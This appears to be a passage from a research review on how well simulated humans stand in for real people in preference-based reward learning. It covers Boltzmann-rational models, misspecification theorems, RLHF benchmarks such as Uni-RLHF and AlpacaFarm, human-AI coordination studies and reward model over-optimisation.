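Researchers often set β, the reliability constant in the Boltzmann-rational model, to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it separately for each kind, by giving the demonstrator a known reward and seeing how well they followed it. With simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on peak rewards, this reduced regret (the share of achievable reward that the robot misses) from 0.37 to 0.11. A learner that knew the exact biases reached 0.05. Estimating β didn't help with optimistic demonstrators, so treating bias as noise helps with some biases but not others.

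Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person once chooses an option that is one point worse than the best. If the learner assumes β is 1, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most 0.37. If it assumes β is 10, the probability is at most 0.00005, so this single choice almost rules out the true reward.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less informative when people were reliable. Which kind of feedback does better in a simulation can therefore depend on how the experimenter sets β.

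They also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to use. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, on which people were already close to optimal. It helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for. The sample is small, and the difficulty of demonstrating was partly due to the controls, but the result agrees with the simulations.

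### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging.

Both measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability for an action to the model's, averaged over what the person actually does. If a person picks A 73% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.014. If the model predicts 95%, it is 0.26.

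The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of the person and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs someone who strongly favours the actions in the data, but in ranges so narrow that the overall divergence from the model barely changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right, since the bias has to be fitted to the data after the fact.

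The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The second average is over the states the person visits. The theorem requires the behaviour of both the person and the model to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the constant c requires. The curve then has at most one peak, so an action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again if the parameter keeps rising. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better.

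Even sensible behaviour can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition also fails when behaviour doesn't depend on the reward, as with the seven-step driver, because the curve is then flat and no positive c satisfies the condition.

The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound can also be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues use the difference between the person's discount and the model's to derive a limit on the divergence. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula allows a divergence of up to 500. A model that gives only a 1% chance to something the person always does has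 a divergence of 4.6. The theorem shows that better models reduce the worst-case error, but it isn't useful for calculating how large the error will be.

### From a simulated person to a real one

The bound also helps to explain when a simulated result should carry over to real people. Suppose a team builds its learner around a synthetic human and then uses it with a real person. The synthetic human is now the model, and the relevant divergence is between the person's choices and the synthetic human's. If the synthetic human in the test behaves exactly as the learner assumes, the divergence during the test is zero, and the team can't tell from success there how large it will be with people. Whether the result carries over depends on how well the synthetic human predicts people's actions in the situations they get themselves into, which a competent simulated agent may never reach.

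If a person does something to which the synthetic human assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the bound no longer limits anything. A script that never makes a particular mistake is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee, even if people make that mistake only rarely.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on human data from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the reward, which was the pad's position. Ten people played, and they often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a single network to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of models of the human, ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation network itself. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the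 model got closer to the imitation network, and they saw no case in which a small error in the model caused a very large error in the reward.

This is weaker evidence about people than it first appears. The "true human" was itself a synthetic human, fitted to pooled data that blurred the differences between the ten players. The models were also varied in only one way, by gradually mixing optimal play with the imitation, so the experiment could not have revealed a dangerous error of another kind.

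Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards badly, since a very small reward and its exact opposite count as close even though optimising them leads to opposite behaviour. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving. If the learner has the discount or the effects of actions even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 on this measure is possible, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common.

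The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones designed to exploit the error, whereas Hong and colleagues assume the reward has a known form and that only one version of it fits the data best. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. That condition is easy to meet when the unknown is the position of a landing pad, but much harder when it is what somebody wants from an assistant.

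They also note that getting β wrong doesn't harm a Boltzmann-rational learner's ranking of behaviours. The apparent conflict with Ghosal and colleagues arises because Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has perfect information about the person's behaviour, while Ghosal and colleagues gave it five pieces of feedback. With so little data, an overconfident learner can't recover from a mistake in the feedback.

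More recent theory offers guarantees that hold only under certain conditions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that must estimate part of its situation. With suitable tuning, the bias this causes shrinks with the square root of the estimation error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning the task. Even if that person's average performance approaches the best possible, an observer may not recover the full reward, because someone can do well without revealing how they rank the bad options. A guarantee is possible if the person is Boltzmann-rational throughout, but the paper points out that they would then have to know the value of every action perfectly, which a learner doesn't.

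### What the experimenter supplies

Armstrong and Mindermann show that no method can separate a person's reward from their biases using behaviour alone, and this limit applies to all of this work. They also show that guessing wrong can lead to high regret. Whatever a robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the observations.

Good predictions of behaviour do not prove that a system has found the right preferences. In the bottom row of the table from Shah and colleagues, a learner with thousands of demonstrations, but without known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrator was competent, recovered 3% of the available reward. Yet it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grid worlds, compared with 62% to 64% for the versions that recovered most of the reward.

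A simulation makes this problem easy to overlook because the experimenter writes both the reward and the bias, and can give the learner whichever it needs. Chan and colleagues gave the learner the bias, while Shah and colleagues gave it known rewards in one version and an assumption that the human was competent in the other. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes an example of how much such help can do, in which a person evaluating pieces of code misses a security flaw, but the learner can still infer the correct values because it knows what the person believes about each piece.

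Researchers have to find out what biases real people have, and these may be less regular than the simulated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A single number like γ or n can't represent a bias that varies with the product.

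The human studies by Ghosal and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by telling people what to aim for. That makes errors measurable and fairly tests how badly people steer. But because the experimenters set the goal, these studies can't show whether a method would find a preference that the person already had.

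## Scripted humans compared with real people in games and control tasks

Telling people what to aim for lets researchers compare them with a synthetic human given the same goal. Researchers can run the same method on feedback from each and score both results against the reward that defines the goal. Video games and simulated robots suit this comparison because their rewards are already defined.

### Paid contractors and a perfect oracle

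In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared learning from people's preferences with learning from a synthetic oracle, which compared pairs of clips using the true reward. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs themselves, spending three to five seconds on each. On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from people ranged from half as efficient as learning from the oracle to equally efficient. On most of seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than 5,500 oracle labels, and often about as good as 3,300 oracle labels.

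The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Other possible causes are labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and their uneven pace, which concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation. An oracle avoids this last problem because it answers instantly. On one robot task, the robot's progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

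On two tasks, people did better than the oracle. For a four-legged robot, they were told to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and this guided the robot better than the similar bonus in the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score. People gave credit for any progress towards passing, and their agent outperformed one trained directly on the score. The oracle therefore isn't an upper limit on what a teacher can achieve, even when it applies the same reward used for scoring.

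This is weak evidence about how people compare with the oracle on any one task. Each human result is a single run, while each oracle result is an average of three or five, and on two of the robot tasks one of the researchers gave the human labels. The paper also can't show whether people and the oracle would rank methods in the same order, because Christiano and colleagues tested their design choices, such as asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree, with synthetic labels only.

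### What people compare when they compare clips

The oracle judges a clip by the total reward earned within it, and so does the learner. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and argue that people judge something else. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable effects, it is

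regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point.

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every move and is five moves from its destination, so V is −5. If it drives two cells closer, its partial return is −2 and it has three moves left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it drives two cells the wrong way, its partial return is also −2 but it has seven moves left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A person who judged by partial return would have no preference between the two clips, but one who judged by regret, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise, would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

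Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to reveal what the task is. If each move added a point instead of subtracting one, every two-move clip would gain four points, and comparisons between these clips would stay the same. But the van would then do best by driving around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

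They then tested both models on 100 randomly generated delivery maps. Each model produced its own labels and learned from them. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often at every dataset size, with and without noise. As they explain, this test shows how well each model could perform if people followed it perfectly, but not which model people follow.

Fifty people recruited online provided 1,812 comparisons. The partial return and regret models each predicted these choices from the true reward, and were scored by log loss, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. The two models therefore gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. People could also answer "same", which neither model can predict.

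The regret model also had an advantage in learning. With about 20 to 90 human labels, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually still did slightly better. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels solely to help that model. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

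These people were unusually well prepared. They learned the rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and took a comprehension test. The researchers removed anyone who scored poorly or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it.

### Testing a method on its own assumption

The experiment on 100 maps is circular as evidence about people. When the synthetic human follows the same rule that the learner assumes people follow, a good score shows that the learner can recover a reward if the assumption is true. A rival method that assumes a different rule can score just as well when its synthetic human follows that rule.

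Such tests can still support claims about how a method works. They are also useful for finding methods that fail even when their assumptions hold, as partial return does in the example of the van that never arrives.

A shared benchmark doesn't remove the problem if it builds in one of the competing assumptions. B-Pref's teachers all judge clips by the rewards within them and then add errors. A learner that assumes preferences depend on regret would probably do worse there because its assumption doesn't match the teachers, even though it fits people better.

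Matching the synthetic human's error rate to real data doesn't remove it either. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) studies how to combine labels from a crowd of annotators, but every crowd is simulated. Each annotator is a B-Pref teacher with random settings, chosen so that most would get 15% to 40% of pairs wrong, close to the 12% to 37% found in an earlier study of people. The method estimates each annotator's reliability from how their answers vary with everyone else's, then weights their votes accordingly. Its labels were more accurate than a majority vote's in about 90% of crowds, mostly by less than four percentage points.

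The mathematics behind this weighting assumes that annotators err independently, and the simulated ones draw their random errors separately. Real annotators may all misread the same instruction, in which case the method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. Chhan and colleagues leave a study with people to future work, so the paper doesn't show whether weighting beats majority voting with a real crowd.

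### The same tasks with crowdsourced labels

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest direct comparison of scripted and human labels in this area. About 100 paid workers, none with a background in robotics or reinforcement learning, compared pairs of clips. A scripted teacher labelled clips from the same tasks using the true reward. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on each set of labels: a plain network that scores each moment separately, and a transformer that considers the whole sequence. They then used each reward model to train agents from recorded behaviour with three algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). The average scores follow, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

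| Tasks and algorithm | Scripted labels, plain network | Scripted labels, transformer | Human labels, plain network | Human labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Walking and running, CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| Walking and running, TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Mazes, IQL | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Mazes, CQL | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
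| Mazes, TD3BC | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand, TD3BC | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The better reward model changes in four of the nine rows when human labels replace scripted ones. Some of these reversals are tiny, and with only three runs per result they could be chance, but all four favor the transformer. It wins four rows with scripted labels and eight with human ones. Switching to human labels lowered the plain network's score in eight rows and raised the transformer's in six. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer is better at picking out key events, which is closer to how people judge a clip. Someone who chose a reward model using the scripted teacher would have had little reason to prefer the transformer.

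The order of the three algorithms is more stable. On the mazes and the robot hand, IQL comes first, CQL second and TD3BC third with every combination of labels and reward model, and most of the gaps are large. IQL and TD3BC are closer on walking and running, and which one leads depends on the labels. With the plain network, TD3BC is one point ahead of IQL with scripted labels and 21 points behind it with human labels.

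Human labels led to higher average scores than scripted labels on each of five Atari games, although three of the differences are negligible. The clearest gain was in Breakout, where the scores were 33.5 and 3.0. Human labels also did better on Qbert, where labels from Christiano and colleagues' contractors had failed. In three simulated driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with human labels and 63% with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues think people notice details that a simple reward function leaves out. Another likely reason is that the score often doesn't change during a short clip of an Atari game. A scripted teacher then has no basis for preferring one clip to another, while a person can still see which player is doing better.

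The workers saw five examples annotated by experts, and the researchers discarded labels from work that matched too few of a set of expert answers. In a trial on one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. An unscreened crowd would presumably differ more from a scripted teacher.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reused these crowdsourced labels to check a claim about active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions to save human effort. Their system keeps many candidate reward models and picks the question with the highest value of

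information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known

If every candidate rates two clips as equal, both answers are equally likely and the system learns nothing from asking. Asking is highly informative when half the candidates confidently favour one clip and half favour the other.

Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of tracking uncertainty, including their own, on 12 tasks with 60 questions each. The simulated annotator was Boltzmann-rational and got about 5% to 15% of labels wrong. Chosen questions were significantly better than random ones for three of the five methods. The gain was largest for an ensemble of separately trained networks, the usual approach. The gain for Zhou and Biyik's own method was small and not statistically significant, though the method learned faster than most of the others with both chosen and random questions.

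With the crowdsourced labels, no method predicted people's preferences well, and none did better by choosing its questions than by asking them at random. Active learning is meant to save human labels, but it saved none in this test. Zhou and Biyik attribute these results to the mixture of annotators, since their methods assume a single person with a single set of preferences. That is plausible, but people may also answer the chosen questions less reliably than the Boltzmann-rational annotator that the formula assumes, which was the doubt raised earlier about B-Pref's advice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

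### Cooking with a partner

In all of these studies, people only make judgments. Errors in a model of the human may matter more when the system has to act alongside someone and respond to them. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare soups in a shared kitchen. Researchers often train agents for such games through self-play, where an agent's partner is a copy of itself. The copies can settle on conventions that work very well between them but that a person would neither understand nor follow.

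In one study, researchers trained a model to imitate recorded human play. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. A study with real people found the same pattern, "though less strongly". The simulation therefore correctly predicted which agents would do better with people, but overstated by how much.

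Another of their experiments suggests why. An agent that planned its moves using a model of its partner beat the alternative only when it had the exact model that controlled the partner. No agent can have an exact model of a person, so some of the advantage in simulation probably came from knowing the partner better than is possible in practice.

Self-play also leaves out people who want something other than the highest score, such as *Overcooked* players who dislike onions and cook only with tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ignored a human player's plan to make tomato soup and spoiled it by adding onions. The agent had trained with a pool of partners that varied in how they scored well but not in their tastes.

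Some later researchers tested with people directly. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), one agent trained on many different conventions scored higher with real users than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Others still rely on Carroll and colleagues' imitation models. *BCR-DRL* (2024) uses them as the human partner in its Overcooked benchmark, on the grounds that later studies confirmed they reproduce human coordination patterns. Because the advantage shrank so much in the original user study, good results with these models are better evidence about which agent will do well with people than about how well it will do.

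### Building houses with a partner

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a more carefully designed human model. In a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The assistant has to infer the goal from the person's actions, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to check one by one.

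The researchers compared eight synthetic humans for the assistant to practise with during training. Two were trained to maximise the reward. Three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with search, which looks several moves ahead for actions that are both useful and likely for a person. The recordings came from 18 sessions by five people, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. The table shows the two reward maximisers and the versions of the other types that used all the recordings. The first column is the typical probability that each model gave to a person's next action when the person was building alone.

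| Human model | Probability of the person's next action | House complete after 10 minutes | House complete after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser with search (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The Boltzmann-rational model, the standard assumption in preference learning, was by far the worst at predicting what people would do. Pure imitation was the best predictor and would have won a test of single actions alone, but it built houses much more slowly than people, probably because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with search because it came close to people on both measures, partly because they had adjusted a setting for this purpose. They also tested every assistant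 with all eight human models. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with imitation and search seemed to do best.

They then compared the chosen AssistanceZero assistant with one trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the recordings of the experienced human assistant. The simulated human needed 245 building actions on average when working alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, and the fine-tuned assistant built 3%. But this comparison was partly circular, because AssistanceZero had trained with the same simulated human.

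The study with people tested whether the advantage depended on that. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants, because people get faster with repetition, and didn't tell them which assistant they had. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, and were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

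The simulated ranking therefore held up with people. This was partly due to the human model, but the gap in simulation was also very large, at 66 actions saved compared with 4, and could have persisted even if the model were fairly inaccurate. Participants also rated an expert human, who was not part of the simulated comparison, at 4.0 out of 5. AssistanceZero still fell short of that rating, which comparing it only with the fine-tuned assistant could not have shown.

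## Language models as stand-in annotators

A program can compute rewards for video games and simulated robots, but no formula can score a chatbot's explanation of the Great Depression. A synthetic human has to read such answers to compare them, so in practice it is a language model. Researchers either fit a reward model to real people's comparisons and use it in place of a person, or prompt a general-purpose model to choose the better answer.

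### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of a human annotator to study over-optimisation. This happens when a system optimised against a reward model learns to exploit the model's mistakes. Its answers improve at first, but eventually get worse while their estimated reward keeps rising.

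Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human annotators. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always picked the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons, optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

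The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence from the original model is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

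The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. At 60,000 answers, a third of that peak gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

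They also point out two limits of the design. People's labels can differ from what they actually want, but the gold model's scores define what counts as good, so this setup leaves out that source of over-optimisation. The gold model and the proxies are also all GPT-3 models, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble a person. If both overrate long answers, for example, longer answers will look like an improvement, and only a person could notice the mistake.

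Researchers still use this design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The reasoning is that M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of those answers beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 41%, provided that K is large enough. The formula fits their data very closely. They call this a "real-world annotation setup", but no person labels anything in it.

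*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Together, these results are strong evidence that optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually backfires, but they don't show how much optimisation real people's labels will support.

### Thirteen simulated annotators

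*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) prompted language models to act as annotators, then repeated much of the experiment with people. Its language models are now old, but few researchers have made such a complete comparison.

The researchers began with LLaMA 7B, a small language model, fine-tuned on 10,000 written examples. This model produced pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers and simulated annotators each chose the better answer in every pair. The researchers trained models on each set of labels. On 805 instructions, they then measured how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels.

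Dubois and colleagues created 13 annotators from different language models and prompts to represent disagreement between people. They also reversed 25% of the labels at random during training to represent people's inconsistency with themselves. B-Pref's Mistake teacher also reverses labels uniformly at random, but at a rate of 10%.

Without the reversals, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the labels should lower the pool's agreement to between 57% and 58%. A thousand simulated training labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

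| System | Win rate with simulated annotators | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, no feedback | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (the starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Expert iteration trains the model on its own best-of-n answers, and Binary FeedME trains it on the preferred answer from each pair without a reward model.

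### What the correlation of 0.98 rests on

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking includes four systems they didn't train, among them GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 won 70% of comparisons judged by people and LLaMA 7B won 7%, so almost any judge would rank GPT-4 higher.

Without the four systems, the correlation is 0.94, based on the six systems in the table that have both figures. Two of those six never learned from feedback. The other four were trained on feedback and are in the same order in both columns. A random ordering of four methods would match one time in 24, so this is real but modest evidence that the simulator ranks methods correctly.

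This evidence excludes DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation, because Dubois and colleagues report no human win rate for it. They also tried Quark and binary reward conditioning, but didn't test them with people because both had done badly during development. The comparison with people therefore couldn't show whether the simulator had underrated those two methods, a limit of any study that tests methods in simulation first and then validates the results with people.

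The simulation was less reliable about the size of each improvement. PPO gained 10 points over the starting model in simulation and 11 with people, but expert iteration gained 5 points in simulation and only 1 with people, and Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation but lost 6 points with people. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly two points, so chance may explain part of these gaps. The best training settings also differed. For example, the penalty for drifting from the starting model needed a different strength with human labels, so a team would have to tune it again.

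### An annotator that was too consistent

In the study, some single GPT-4 prompts looked better than the pool because they agreed with the human majority more often. The best reached 68% agreement, compared with 66% for a person. Anyone choosing a simulator by agreement would therefore have picked a single prompt over the pool.

With human labels, win rates rose as the researchers optimised harder against the reward model, then fell. The noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell, which would have led a researcher to optimise for much too long. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

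Dubois and colleagues think the reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. They defined variance as how often a label disagrees with the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4. The pool of 13 annotators scored 0.26 without the random reversals and 0.43 with them, so a reversal rate below 25% would probably have matched people better. Inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which has more mistakes to exploit. Over-optimisation was strongest when the pool was combined with random reversals, and it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

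Noise can't fully explain over-optimisation, because it still appeared in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold model's labels were always consistent. A consistent annotator may only delay it. Dubois and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model, larger than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, and stopped their AlpacaFarm experiments at 1,024 answers per question. With more optimisation, the GPT-4 results might also have started to decline.

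The random reversals made the pool about as unreliable as people overall, but unlike people's mistakes, they were no more common on close pairs.

### A good simulator can be a poor teacher

Dubois and colleagues also asked whether a model trained on simulated labels could go straight to users. They took PPO models trained on three sources of labels and had people compare each with Davinci003:

| Labels used for PPO training | Win rate with people |
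|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 with random reversals | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on labels from the simulator that best reproduced the effects of human feedback gave a model that people liked no better than the starting point, while training on the consistent GPT-4 labels gave a clearly better one. A company that only wants a good chatbot should therefore prefer consistent labels, but a researcher who wants to predict how a method will behave with human feedback needs labels about as inconsistent as people's. One annotator is unlikely to suit both purposes, and you can't tell which it suits from how often it agrees with people.

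Human labels still produced the best model, by five points. These results cover a narrow group of people and tasks, since 13 crowdworkers provided the human feedback and the instructions were simple. The researchers also chose crowdworkers whose judgements matched theirs more than 70% of the time, which presumably made the human labels more uniform.

People and simulated annotators both favoured longer answers. Best-of-16 sampling doubled the average length, from 278 characters to 570, so part of the agreement between them may reflect a shared preference for length. The simulated annotators also favoured whichever answer came first in the prompt, and answers from the same model as the annotator. Dubois and colleagues shuffled the answers to cancel the order bias, and limited the other by giving every method the same training data.

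### Simulated people answering questions

A preference learning system can also ask people what they want, instead of having annotators judge finished answers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE, the method compared with CLIPR in the kitchen tests. GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes, then predicted the participant's answers to new questions. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles someone would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and what counts as a valid email address.

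The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing the participants. For articles, each persona was a short biography listing education, job and hobbies. For email addresses, it was an exact pattern that a valid address must match. For the bread question, it was an ethical outlook, such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics."

Methods that did better with simulated participants generally also did better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that a single prompt may not capture the subtleties of people's moral reasoning. One real participant objected to stealing bread to get back at the company that made it, but not to stealing it to feed a family. A persona built from a named ethical theory may never draw that distinction.

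The success with email addresses is more surprising, because real participants there were inconsistent. One said that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A persona with an exact pattern is consistent, yet the methods ranked in largely the same order with personas as with people. But both the success and the failure rest on very few comparisons, since the human study compared only four methods on email addresses and four on moral reasoning, with about 20 to 30 people each.

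Simulated participants also couldn't show whether GATE is easy for people to use, which was half the argument for using it. Real participants generally found answering its questions no more mentally demanding than writing out their preferences, and often less so. GPT-4 can't report comparable mental effort, and the researchers had to count questions instead of minutes to compare the simulated and human results.

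### What a check on fifty pairs can show

AlpacaFarm's comparison with people was unusually thorough. Researchers often check only a small sample of simulated labels against human ones, as *PanicToCalm* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2025) did for a chatbot that counsels people during panic attacks. GPT-4o played the client and rated the chatbot's candidate replies for empathy and for how clearly they told the client what to do. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated replies at each turn and trained the chatbot with DPO on 19,103 pairs, which included judgements about when to move to the next stage of counselling.

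To validate the labels, three experts each chose the better reply in 50 pairs. Their majority vote matched GPT-4o's choice in 44 of them (88%). The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 94%, so the check can't distinguish a simulator that is wrong on about 6% of pairs from one that is wrong on about 24%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take about 450 pairs.

Besides the sample size, another problem is that the experts didn't agree with each other very strongly. Their agreement was 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an interval from 0.208 to 0.622, so a different panel might have produced different majorities. The pairs were also probably easy to judge, because each put the best-rated candidate reply against the worst. Finally, experts can say which reply follows good practice, but they can't say which one would have helped someone during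 a panic attack.

Agreement depends on how hard the pairs are and how consistent the people are, so a model's agreement rate means little without a person's rate on the same pairs. For the same reason, 88% isn't a better result than AlpacaFarm's 65%.

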